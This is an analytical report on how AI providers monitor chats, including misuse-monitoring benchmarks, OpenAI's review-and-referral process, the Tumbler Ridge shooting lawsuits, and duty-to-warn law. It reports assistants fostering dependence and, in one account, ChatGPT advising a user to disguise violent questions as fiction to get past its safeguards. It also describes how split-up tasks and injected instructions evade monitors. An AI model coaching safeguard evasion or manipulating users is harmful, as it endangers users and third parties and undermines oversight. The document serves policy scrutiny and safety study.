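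In 705 conversations with people who showed signs of delusion, the system flagged 14.9% of the assistant's replies, and the flags came in runs. After a reply in which the assistant encouraged the user to stay for its own sake, the next reply was about seven times as likely as average to do the same. An isolated flag may mean little, but the provider could use a run of flags to identify a conversation that is going badly wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether such runs predict harm to the user.

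Scoring replies lets the provider avoid labelling a user as delusional or suicidal. But replies can still reveal private information, because they often repeat what the user has said. For example, "I'm sorry you've felt so low since you stopped the lithium" reveals the user's mood and medication history. The method also can't detect what the assistant fails to do. When GPT-5.5 answered a question about pasta and hardly responded to the signs of distress, none of the eight detectors would have flagged anything.

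Role-play is another weak point. In chats from Replika, an AI companion app, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies as cases where the chatbot claimed to have a body. Most of those replies contained stage directions like those in shared fiction, such as a character taking the user's hand. Akpinar and colleagues couldn't say whether the model was right to take them literally.

### Finding harm before it is done

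Aggregate reports usually arrive late. In August, Anthropic published the outside studies of chats from April and May. That is soon enough to correct a pattern of bad advice, but much too late to stop someone who is using an assistant to commit a crime.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether automated monitors could detect misuse in time. Its transcripts, about 6,200 in all, feature AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as e-mail. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail. A monitor gets full credit only if it first raises the alarm between when the agent first commits to something harmful and when it completes the harmful task. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent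 e-mail and sends off stolen passwords at message 68, so a first alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

The researchers compared 17 versions of the monitors. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, monitors that judged the agent's actions would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time for split-up tasks and 99% for hidden instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the messages were barely better than chance on hidden instructions, at 52%. All the monitors did poorly at raising the alarm at the right time when the user had split up the task.

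Pramod and colleagues gave their monitors all the requests in one transcript. The football fan would be harder to catch if he spread his questions across separate chats. In an ordinary chat, the harmful act also usually happens where the monitor can't see it.

False alarms would be another obstacle, as they are whenever the harm being monitored is rare. The benchmark allows a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At the 10% limit, a million ordinary chats would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

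### Who does the measuring

Anyone can count the cruel posts on a public forum and complain if the moderators don't act. With an assistant, the company that made the model also holds the evidence and chooses what to measure and what counts as a bad reply. When OpenAI reports a 65% improvement, it is measuring its own model against its own definitions. It did consult more than 170 clinicians, and those who rated replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so someone could reasonably disagree with OpenAI's standard.

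Anthropic's programme with outside researchers goes further. The three research teams chose their own questions and could publish unflattering findings. Anthropic could object only on grounds of privacy, safety, confidentiality or accuracy, and it released the grouped data the teams had received. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the data groups in each study, mainly descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

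Still, Anthropic chose researchers it already knew and trusted, and it decides whether there will be another round. The researchers couldn't read any of the Claude conversations. If Claude had described its own flattery as "supportive listening", they would have had no direct way to notice. They could test their questions on WildChat, whose chats are public, but Anthropic found that some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. An outside auditor who could read a small sample of chats under strict rules would catch more of these errors, though some users would lose some privacy. Laws that require companies to publish safety figures and specify how to count them could also help.

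An outside auditor still wouldn't do much for the woman who has stopped taking her pills. If Clio shows that hundreds of people are getting poor advice about psychiatric medication, Anthropic can retrain Claude, and someone who asks next month may get a better answer, but she needs someone to notice this week. An aggregate report protects her privacy by omitting her name and grouping her with 399 other people, which also prevents anyone who reads it from finding her.

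## Flagging single conversations for human review and the police

To help a particular person promptly, someone has to see that person's conversation. On public forums, moderators do this. OpenAI uses software and several layers of staff, and has published an outline of how they work together.

### From an automated flag to a referral

In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI describes four stages that a conversation about violence can go through.

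1. Automated systems look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, which may lead to a ban, or escalate the case.
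3. Investigators examine the few cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. They rate the risk against set criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the investigators conclude that the user poses an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI makes a referral, which means it passes the user's details and conversation to the police or another authority.

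Suppose the football fan asks ChatGPT where the referee lives, and a classifier flags the question. The reviewer looks back and finds that on Monday he wrote that she would regret giving the penalty. The case goes to the investigators, who know whom he is angry with and when she is next refereeing, but not whether he owns a weapon, has hurt anyone before, or says this sort of thing after every defeat. They have until Saturday to decide, mostly from what he typed, whether to send the police to his home.

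Most cases stop earlier. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including most bans for violence, stays between the company and the user.

The woman who has stopped taking her pills would probably not reach the fourth stage, because she is a danger only to herself. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* says the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The April post mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. For users in distress, it describes relying mainly on the model to suggest a helpline or someone they trust.

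The first stage also finds only what the company has decided to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI at first didn't see how many disturbing conversations people were having with ChatGPT. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and nobody was yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Forum readers, by contrast, can be alarmed by something no moderator thought to forbid.

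### What a moderator has that a reviewer lacks

A forum moderator can also ban someone or call the police, but usually acts on words that other members have read. If the moderator mistakes a running joke for a threat, other members can say so. If the moderator ignores a real threat, any of them can call the police. Mother Jones (2026), in an April article on chatbots and mass shootings, draws the same contrast between social media and chatbots.

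OpenAI's reviewers have some advantages over a volunteer moderator: training, time set aside for the work, and access to messages the user would never have posted in public. But nobody else is in a position to notice when they make a mistake. Users can appeal a ban, but the published process gives them no chance to explain themselves before a referral to the police, so they may first learn of one when officers arrive. If OpenAI decides not to refer a case, the person in danger can't appeal either, because she doesn't know OpenAI was considering it.

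### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a teenager in British Columbia, Canada, but decided not to tell the police. The teenager had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Mother Jones reports that company leaders decided the case fell short of their threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm.

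On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. Canadian police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI and the people now suing it disagree about how the company reached its decision in June. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs say that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer denies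 that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not say whether the investigators had recommended a report.

The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged that the company already had a system for catching banned users who come back. The system missed her, and OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

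O'Leary also explained in her letter how the criteria for a referral have changed. In June 2025 the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Under the new criteria, OpenAI may treat someone as an imminent risk even if the conversation doesn't mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on the thresholds for automated flags.

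According to the letter, OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months" earlier, so the company may have begun to loosen them before the attack. New criteria help with an old case only if someone reopens it, and O'Leary didn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence. Such a review would have been a fairly easy way to find people the old threshold had missed.

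In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter for not alerting the police (Fortune, 2026). The premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to DW.

In September, Mother Jones published what it described as parts of the chats. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine didn't disclose its sources, and OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment. In the magazine's version, the user had asked about a mass killing at a real, well-known shopping mall on her first account. On her second, ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction, and then gave her tactical information.

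If this is accurate, the reviewers in June could see a named target, and the decision not to report is harder to defend even by the old standard. The advice on the second account would also have weakened safeguards beyond the model's own refusals, because someone who learns to call a plan a story will probably look more harmless to a classifier and a human reviewer.

### Whether a report would have prevented it

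Mother Jones says it is hard to know whether a report from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the family and had seen several warning signs. They had gone to the home in 2023 after the teenager started a fire, and they had once taken guns away and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily.

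Still, the report would have added days of messages about shooting people, which suggest what a teenager might do. A fire and a hospital stay suggest only that she is in trouble. Someone who had all of this in one file might have treated her differently, and might have thought again about any guns in the house. Neither OpenAI nor the police could put that file together, because OpenAI had only the chats and the police had everything else.

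The requirement that a risk be imminent may have been the wrong test. The attack came eight months after the flag, so anyone who argued in June that it wasn't imminent was probably right. But with months of warning, the police can do more than they can with hours, such as talking to relatives and finding out whether the person can get a weapon. A strict test of imminence excludes many of the cases where a report would be most useful. It also excludes many people who talk about violence months away and never commit it, which is presumably why OpenAI adopted it.

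The time available for review varied widely in other attacks. Mother Jones cites court documents, first reported by CNN, on a boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in 2025. He had sent ChatGPT hundreds of queries over nearly four months to prepare, so a reviewer would have had time to read them. In April 2025, the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to make his gun ready to fire about three minutes before the shooting began. By then it was too late for a human reviewer to help, and only the model could have, by not answering. His earlier chats included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court, so a reviewer might have been able to intervene before that day, though on much vaguer evidence.

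A ban without a referral takes a tool away from the user, but it also carries a risk, because the provider can no longer monitor the user unless it recognises their next account. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the June ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending the user to another chatbot. OpenAI's ban gave nobody in Tumbler Ridge a warning, whereas the regulars on a forum know when a member is banned for threats and can watch for him.

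### The farmer in Brazil

A case from Brazil shows the opposite danger. According to Rijo, who draws on a Kyrgyz news site's summary of BBC reporting, authorities there arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13, 2026, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

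His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Nobody has publicly settled either point. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life, and the 54 days would matter little by comparison.

The lawyer's complaint still matters, because half a conversation can mislead. Suppose the police receive a message in which the football fan writes, "Yes, outside her house, on Saturday." He may have been agreeing to an ambush that the assistant proposed, continuing a crime story they were writing together, or answering a question about where he planned to leave a written apology. The police can't tell which without the message before it. On a forum, they and the man's lawyer could read the whole thread.

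OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to consider the surrounding conversation, so if the lawyer is right, the police who arrested the farmer knew less than the people who reported him. A provider that makes a referral should send both halves of the conversation, even if it has a decent reason to send only the user's words, such as a rule to disclose as little as possible. The assistant's half may contain evidence that clears the user, and it may also contain evidence against the company, as the reported chats from the second Tumbler Ridge account would.

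### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. It announced the figure on October 30 and claimed that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, according to Rijo, it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other a Florida television station's story about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. The farmer's case has not been resolved, so it shows that a referral can lead to an arrest but does not yet show that there was a plot to disrupt.

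Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria that O'Leary described have changed what it does.

Two other numbers would be more useful for judging how good the decisions are: how many referrals the police looked into and found groundless, and how many people went on to hurt someone after OpenAI had reviewed their chats and decided against a referral. OpenAI may not know the first, since police forces don't generally tell companies how a tip turned out. It could estimate the second by searching its records for the names of people charged with serious attacks, as it did by hand after Tumbler Ridge.

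OpenAI already publishes more exact counts of other contacts with authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. This material is easier to report in bulk than violent text, partly because an image can be illegal in itself and software can recognise copies of images investigators already know. A violent sentence is usually legal, and either a novelist or a murderer might write it.

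In the same six months, governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data, along with more than 700 ordinary ones. An officer who makes either kind of request already has some reason to be interested in the person, so a warning about someone the police have never heard of has to come from the company or from somebody who knows him.

### A thousand dangerous people in a billion

Reporting everyone who looks dangerous is not an option, because dangerous people are so rare. Suppose an assistant has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are truly dangerous, and an impressive classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It would flag 900 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. If the police visited them all, they would visit more than 1,100 harmless people for every dangerous one.

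Suppose a second check of the same quality looks only at the people the first one flagged, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It flags 90% of the 900 dangerous people, or 810, and 0.1% of the million harmless ones, or 1,000. Nearly half of the people still flagged are dangerous. The second check wrongly clears 90 dangerous people, but it also clears about 999,000 harmless ones.

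The improvement depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes, and in practice they probably don't, because a reviewer usually reads the same text that the classifier flagged. If the classifier flags a man's crime story as a confession, the reviewer may well mistake it for one too. The table shows what happens if the second check still catches 90% of the dangerous users but clears fewer of the harmless people the first check flagged.

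| Stage | Dangerous users left | Harmless users left | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Second check clears 99.9% of the harmless | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Second check clears 99% | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Second check clears 90% | 810 | 100,000 | 0.8% |

Even a reviewer who dismisses nine out of ten false alarms would leave more than 120 harmless people on the list for every dangerous one.

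A second check is most likely to be independent if it uses different information. For example, the wording of a violent story doesn't determine whether its author has bought a gun or told a colleague about the same plan. Mother Jones describes teams of mental health and law enforcement specialists that assess threats by gathering information from people who know the person before deciding what to do. OpenAI has hired people with similar expertise, but they can't call the writer's relatives. A referral is therefore partly a way for a company to get an independent check, and it requires handing over someone's private conversation.

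The result also depends on how many dangerous users there are, which nobody knows. With two fully independent checks, 89% of the list would be correct if there were 10,000 dangerous users in the billion instead of 1,000, and 7.5% if there were 100. The calculation also assumes that dangerous people reveal themselves to the assistant. If only half of the 1,000 mention what they have in mind, even a perfect chain of checks would miss 500 of them.

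OpenAI's actual referrals are far fewer than in this example. Even if all of the roughly 200 referrals had been mistakes, the company would have wrongly reported about 1 in 4.5 million of its 900 million users that quarter. So OpenAI is not reporting innocent people en masse. But we can't tell from the low number whether it also fails to report dangerous people. Its reviewers may be very good at setting harmless cases aside, or the bar may still be so high that they set aside many dangerous ones too.

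### The people who read the flags

In the example, reviewers still have to read what about a million harmless people wrote, even though the police never contact them. At ten minutes per person, that takes around 167,000 hours. If the classifier produced this list once a year, fewer than 100 full-time staff could review it. If it produced a new list of the same length every week, the company would need more than 4,000.

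Classifiers that score messages instead of users can generate even more work. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to OpenAI figures cited by Mother Jones. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would raise 2.5 million false alarms every day. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 5,200 people working eight-hour shifts. A provider avoids this by setting the threshold much higher, or by sorting the flags so that staff see the most alarming first. Either way, staff never see some dangerous users' messages, or see them too late.

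In August 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One woman who did the work felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. These reviewers are separate from the Project Lily contractors.

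Real danger is rare, which makes the job harder to do well. A reviewer who reads 48 flags a day from the classifier in the example would come across a dangerous user about once every 23 working days. In between, she would read more than 1,000 messages from people who were writing thrillers, quoting song lyrics or wishing their boss dead, and she might naturally start to expect the next one to be harmless too. Cases that do look serious bring a different kind of pressure. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told Bond that the staff know they may have to make a decision they will think about for the rest of their lives.

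Providers seem to miss worrying conversations often, although the evidence is thin. One threat assessment specialist described to Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases of possible violence, most of them in workplaces, in which the person had used a chatbot. Investigators found the chats only after someone other than the provider had raised the alarm, though some of the chats may have been difficult for any provider to review.

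### People who stop confiding

Referrals to the police may also discourage people from telling an assistant things they would be better off saying. No study seems to have measured how much people censor themselves with AI assistants because a chat might reach the police. The survey by Tran and colleagues suggests that vague doubts about privacy don't stop everyone, but the experiment with the virtual interviewer suggests that people are less afraid to open up when they believe no human is involved. A user who has read about the farmer in Brazil has less reason to believe that.

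If fear of the police silenced even 1% of the roughly 1.35 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, 13,500 people a week would stay silent, compared with about 200 referrals in three months. OpenAI's August 2025 policy was not to refer suicidal users to the police at all, but someone in despair can hardly be expected to know that. How much they would lose by staying silent depends on whether the assistant would have helped them, and the evidence from scattered hints of distress suggests that some models often don't help.

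People with frightening thoughts about hurting others have more reason to worry, because theirs is the kind of message that OpenAI does refer to the police. A man who is horrified by his own anger may be looking for a way to calm down, and finding one would make the people around him safer. If he decides the subject is too risky to raise, no one will notice that he needs help.

Dangerous users may hold back too, which can be good or bad. If someone planning an attack stops asking an assistant for advice, the threat of a referral has deterred them from using a capable helper. If they keep asking but disguise the plan, reviewers will find it harder to detect. A threat assessment source with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and carry on. Publicity about referrals could therefore lower the share of dangerous people that the classifier catches while false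 alarms stay the same.

Providers could reduce needless fear by explaining more precisely what they do and do not report. For example, someone who has just had a suicidal thought would find it useful to read "We do not call the police about suicidal thoughts", if the provider intended to keep to that. Publishing precise rules about violence is riskier, because an attacker could learn from them what to leave out of a conversation.

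### Wrongful reports and prevented attacks

If the police stopped one in four of the 810 dangerous people left after two independent checks, they would prevent about 200 attacks. There would also be 1,000 wrongful reports, or five for each attack prevented. With the less independent check, which left 100,000 harmless people, there would be nearly 500 wrongful reports for each attack prevented.

Whether five or 500 wrongful reports are acceptable depends on what each one leads to. If an officer looks up a name, finds no gun licence and no history of violence, and closes the file, even 500 might be tolerable to save eight lives. If each leads to 54 days in custody, five add up to 270 days in jail for people who did nothing. The same referral could have either consequence, depending on the country and the officer who receives it. OpenAI decides whether to report someone but has little control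 over what follows.

The one-in-four figure may be too high, because the police sometimes receive a warning and fail to act on it. A former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that the police have often not responded appropriately to the reports they received. If the police stopped only one in 20 of the dangerous people, the same list would produce about 25 wrongful reports for each attack prevented.

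These numbers support looser criteria than OpenAI used in June 2025, provided that the police respond to a first report with a quiet check rather than an immediate arrest. A user who spends days describing shootings, in enough detail to alarm trained staff, belongs to a much smaller and more worrying group than the million people in the example. The staff didn't need to think an attack was likely to justify reporting her. If users like her had even a 1 in 500 chance of attacking, and a quiet police check would prevent half of those attacks, reporting all of them would mean about 1,000 checks for each attack prevented. Many people would accept 1,000 quiet checks to prevent eight deaths and some 25 injuries. They would be much less likely to accept 1,000 visits from armed officers.

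This reasoning is easy to apply to one account when everyone knows what happened. O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account is believable, but it's harder to know how many other accounts look the same. The world's police forces can probably handle 300 a year. If there are 300,000, reviewers can't apply the new criteria quite as they appear to be written, and will have to use a further threshold that the company hasn't described.

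A company's incentives are unlikely to lead it to the right threshold for reporting users. Before a disaster, it has reasons not to report. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations often talk themselves out of reporting because they fear making a wrongful report. After a disaster, the company has reason to fear reporting too little. The families of people killed by a user whom OpenAI failed to report can sue, and the case becomes international news. A man whom the police question for an afternoon because of a short story will usually want to forget about it. If only failures to report become public, the company's safest course is to report more and more people, whether or not the extra reports prevent anything.

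## Legal duties to warn others and to publish safety figures

Courts and legislatures could leave companies less choice about whom to report. They could impose a *duty to warn*, requiring a provider to act when a conversation shows that somebody is in danger. They could also impose a *duty to publish*, requiring the provider to tell the public how well its whole system of flags, reviews and referrals works.

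On the football forum, any reader who sees the threat against the referee can ring the police. A private conversation with an AI has no such reader, so a duty to warn would require the provider to make the call. A duty to publish safety figures would let outsiders scrutinise the provider. Hardly anyone can scrutinise OpenAI at the moment, although it can watch its users.

Each duty leaves a gap without the other. A company that only had to warn others could make thousands of bad referrals without outsiders noticing. If it only had to publish safety figures, it could ignore every threat as long as it accurately reported doing so.

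### The Tarasoff ruling

Lawyers who favour a duty to warn usually start from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational and let him go after making him promise to stay away from Tarasoff, but he then killed her.

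The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person if the therapist concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is likely to attack that person. In California, a therapist now meets this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the potential victim and the police.

Poddar's doctors had already told the police, which is what OpenAI's critics say it should have done in June 2025. Tarasoff's parents sued because that hadn't saved her. If courts applied the same duty to AI companies, telling the police might not be enough, and the provider might also have to contact the person in danger. It could probably find the referee, since the angry fan typed her name. But hearing from a software company that a stranger has been asking where she lives would frighten her badly, and most such warnings might be false alarms.

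Lior counts 29 American states that impose a duty on therapists to warn or protect. Another 17 have a permissive rule, which lets therapists disclose a threat without requiring it, and four recognise no such duty. OpenAI's policy resembles the permissive rule, since the company decides case by case whether to pass on a dangerous conversation.

### Whether a provider is like a therapist

People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. *Tarasoff* made an exception for therapists, and extending it to AI companies takes four premises:

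1. The provider has a special relationship with the user.
2. The provider knows, or should know, that the user is dangerous.
3. The provider can identify the likely victim.
4. The provider can do something to protect that person.

The relationship is the weakest part of the comparison. A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient and gets to know him, while OpenAI accepts almost anyone as a user and doesn't provide treatment, even if many users talk to ChatGPT as they would to a therapist. Lior thinks courts could still extend the duty to new relationships. She adds that the duty would be easier to justify for AI companies in one respect, because they owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients and would breach less of it by warning others. But they owe less confidentiality partly because they have a weaker relationship with users, which also makes a special duty harder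 to justify.

How much a provider knows about a conversation depends on whether software or people have reviewed it. Lior calls the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward on this point, because software flagged the account and people then reviewed it. *Gavalas v. Google* is harder. In March 2026 a father alleged that Gemini had encouraged his son Jonathan to kill himself so that Jonathan and the chatbot could "be together". According to the complaint, Jonathan's account drew 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks, and Google never restricted or suspended it.

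If no employee read those flags, Google may not have known that he was in danger. Under the *Tarasoff* standard, it would also matter whether Google *should* have known, and 38 flags seem like a good reason for an employee to look at his conversations. The flags alone would not justify calling the police, because a crime novelist could trigger as many in a month.

*Tarasoff* also involved a named victim, but many violent conversations don't name one. Someone who describes shooting people may have no target yet, or may have a whole school in mind. Since *Tarasoff*, some courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others have required a closer link between the danger and a particular victim. A stalking case in California resembles *Tarasoff* more than Tumbler Ridge does. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit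 by a woman using the name Jane Doe. She alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but didn't warn anyone named in his chats, and that it had once deactivated his account after flagging it for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons".

When the user is the one in danger, as Jonathan Gavalas was, there is no third party to protect. Lior would consider extending the duty to such cases, with a warning to the authorities or a family member, depending on the user's age and circumstances.

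A therapist can see the patient again, speak to him face to face or try to have him confined. An AI provider can restrict the account or contact the police, but it may know little about the user beyond an e-mail address. It also controls what the assistant tells the user, and Poddar's doctors had no equivalent power.

That control gives plaintiffs an argument that doesn't need *Tarasoff*. Poddar's doctors didn't help him plan the killing, but if an assistant gives an attacker tactical advice, the victims can say that the company's own product contributed to the harm. Negligence law generally requires people to take care not to injure others through their own conduct. Plaintiffs can also claim that the chatbot is a defective product, as Gavalas's father does. A court would then have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product and what a defect means in a system whose workings are hard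 to explain. In Lior's view, one advantage of a duty to warn is that courts could largely avoid those questions and look at what the company's people did once they had warning signs.

### Objections to a duty to warn

Predicting violence is difficult even for trained psychotherapists, and a provider's reviewers may have no clinical training and can't question the user or watch him answer. These difficulties are a good objection to a law that punishes every wrong prediction, but a weaker one to a law that requires reasonable care. A company could meet that standard by hiring qualified people, giving them enough time and following a sensible procedure, even if some of its predictions are wrong.

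A more serious objection is that an AI company holds the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, while a therapist has a limited number of patients. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could push companies to surveil their users, and that governments might then misuse what the companies collect.

A law that penalizes companies only for failing to report will produce too many reports, however careful the reviewers are. Suppose a company has to pay $50 million if it fails to report someone who then carries out an attack, while a report costs $200 in staff time and frees it from liability. The company saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 250,000, which would include a great many people who were only temporarily upset. If each wrongful report also cost the company $5,000, it would stop reporting people whose chance was below about 1 in 9,600.

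A badly drafted duty could also discourage monitoring. If it covers only what a company knows, the company can escape it by not looking. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, now that there is clear evidence of serious harm. They probably would if a company had switched off a working classifier on its lawyers' advice, but it would be harder to blame a small company that had never built one.

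American law provides a precedent for requiring reports without requiring a search. Online providers must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but they don't have to look for it. OpenAI looks for it anyway, but companies may be less eager to look for violent intentions, which are much harder for software to recognise.

A law is also more likely to survive in court if it leaves out a duty to search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, and Lior notes that a broad duty could violate it in some situations. When a company reads chats because the state requires it, that is closer to a government search than when it reads them under its own policy.

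### Where the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits stand

Families and survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are suing OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California, mainly alleging that the company was negligent in not reporting the attacker's chats to the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that 30 new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said in September that these suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

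The province then sued too. Its complaint argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Even if OpenAI had a duty to call, the plaintiffs will have to show that the call would have made a difference, which is harder to prove because the police already knew the family.

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions in which OpenAI argues that the courts of British Columbia, rather than California, should hear the cases. The company points out that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia, and that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI may also raise these questions in its defence, since the police, mental health services, gun regulators and schools all had some chance to prevent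 the attack.

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the attacker's ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the release date as December 8. Conversations about making weapons and explosives will be excluded, and the two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing them under seal.

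OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding concerns one company's argument in one case, but if other judges follow it, chats with an assistant could have less protection under American law than ordinary e-mail, and providers would have one less reason to refuse requests for those chats.

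The order decides what the public may read and leaves open whether OpenAI owed anybody a warning. But Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". So a jury could hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT wrote without deciding whether AI companies have a duty to warn. A settlement would also leave that question open.

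### Rules written in advance

Lawsuits establish what companies should have done only after somebody has been hurt. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes setting the rules beforehand. It covers private conversations that show signs of violent planning before anyone has made a public threat or clearly broken the law. These conversations seem to fall between the two American phone numbers in the title, 988 for the suicide and crisis line and 911 for emergency services.

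The framework separates what a provider does within its own service from what it tells the government. When a threat of serious violence is credible, specific and imminent, a human reviews the case and the provider refers it to the authorities. When content is worrying but not clearly illegal, the provider may decide how to respond. If the user seems to be in crisis, the provider might direct them to the 988 crisis line.

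Every provider the law covers would also have to maintain a violence escalation policy, disclose it and follow it. The policy would have to include privacy protections, and providers would have no general duty to monitor conversations. The law would hold them accountable for carrying out the policy in good faith. This should reduce the pressure to report everyone, because a company could defend a decision that turned out badly by showing that it had followed the policy.

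The football fan who names the referee, the place and the day would probably meet the standard for a referral, but the teenager in Tumbler Ridge might not have met it. OpenAI's leaders decided in June 2025 that her account did not pose a "credible and imminent" risk, and NYU's standard also requires the threat to be specific. OpenAI would again have had discretion over the decision.

A disclosed policy would still have let parents, police forces and legislators read OpenAI's threshold before the attack and object to it. The plaintiffs allege that the company's global affairs team overruled the investigators, which OpenAI denies. If the policy had left such decisions to the investigators, overruling them would have been a breach that a regulator could punish, whatever the user went on to do.

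The weakness is that a company could write an undemanding policy and follow it. A law would need to set minimum requirements, such as having a trained person review every flag above a certain level within a day. In April 2026, OpenAI published much of what such a policy would contain, but it wrote the rules itself and can change them whenever it likes.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). It includes measures to make harmful replies from chatbots less likely. It also provides for crisis intervention protocols, which would cover violence as well as suicide and self-harm.

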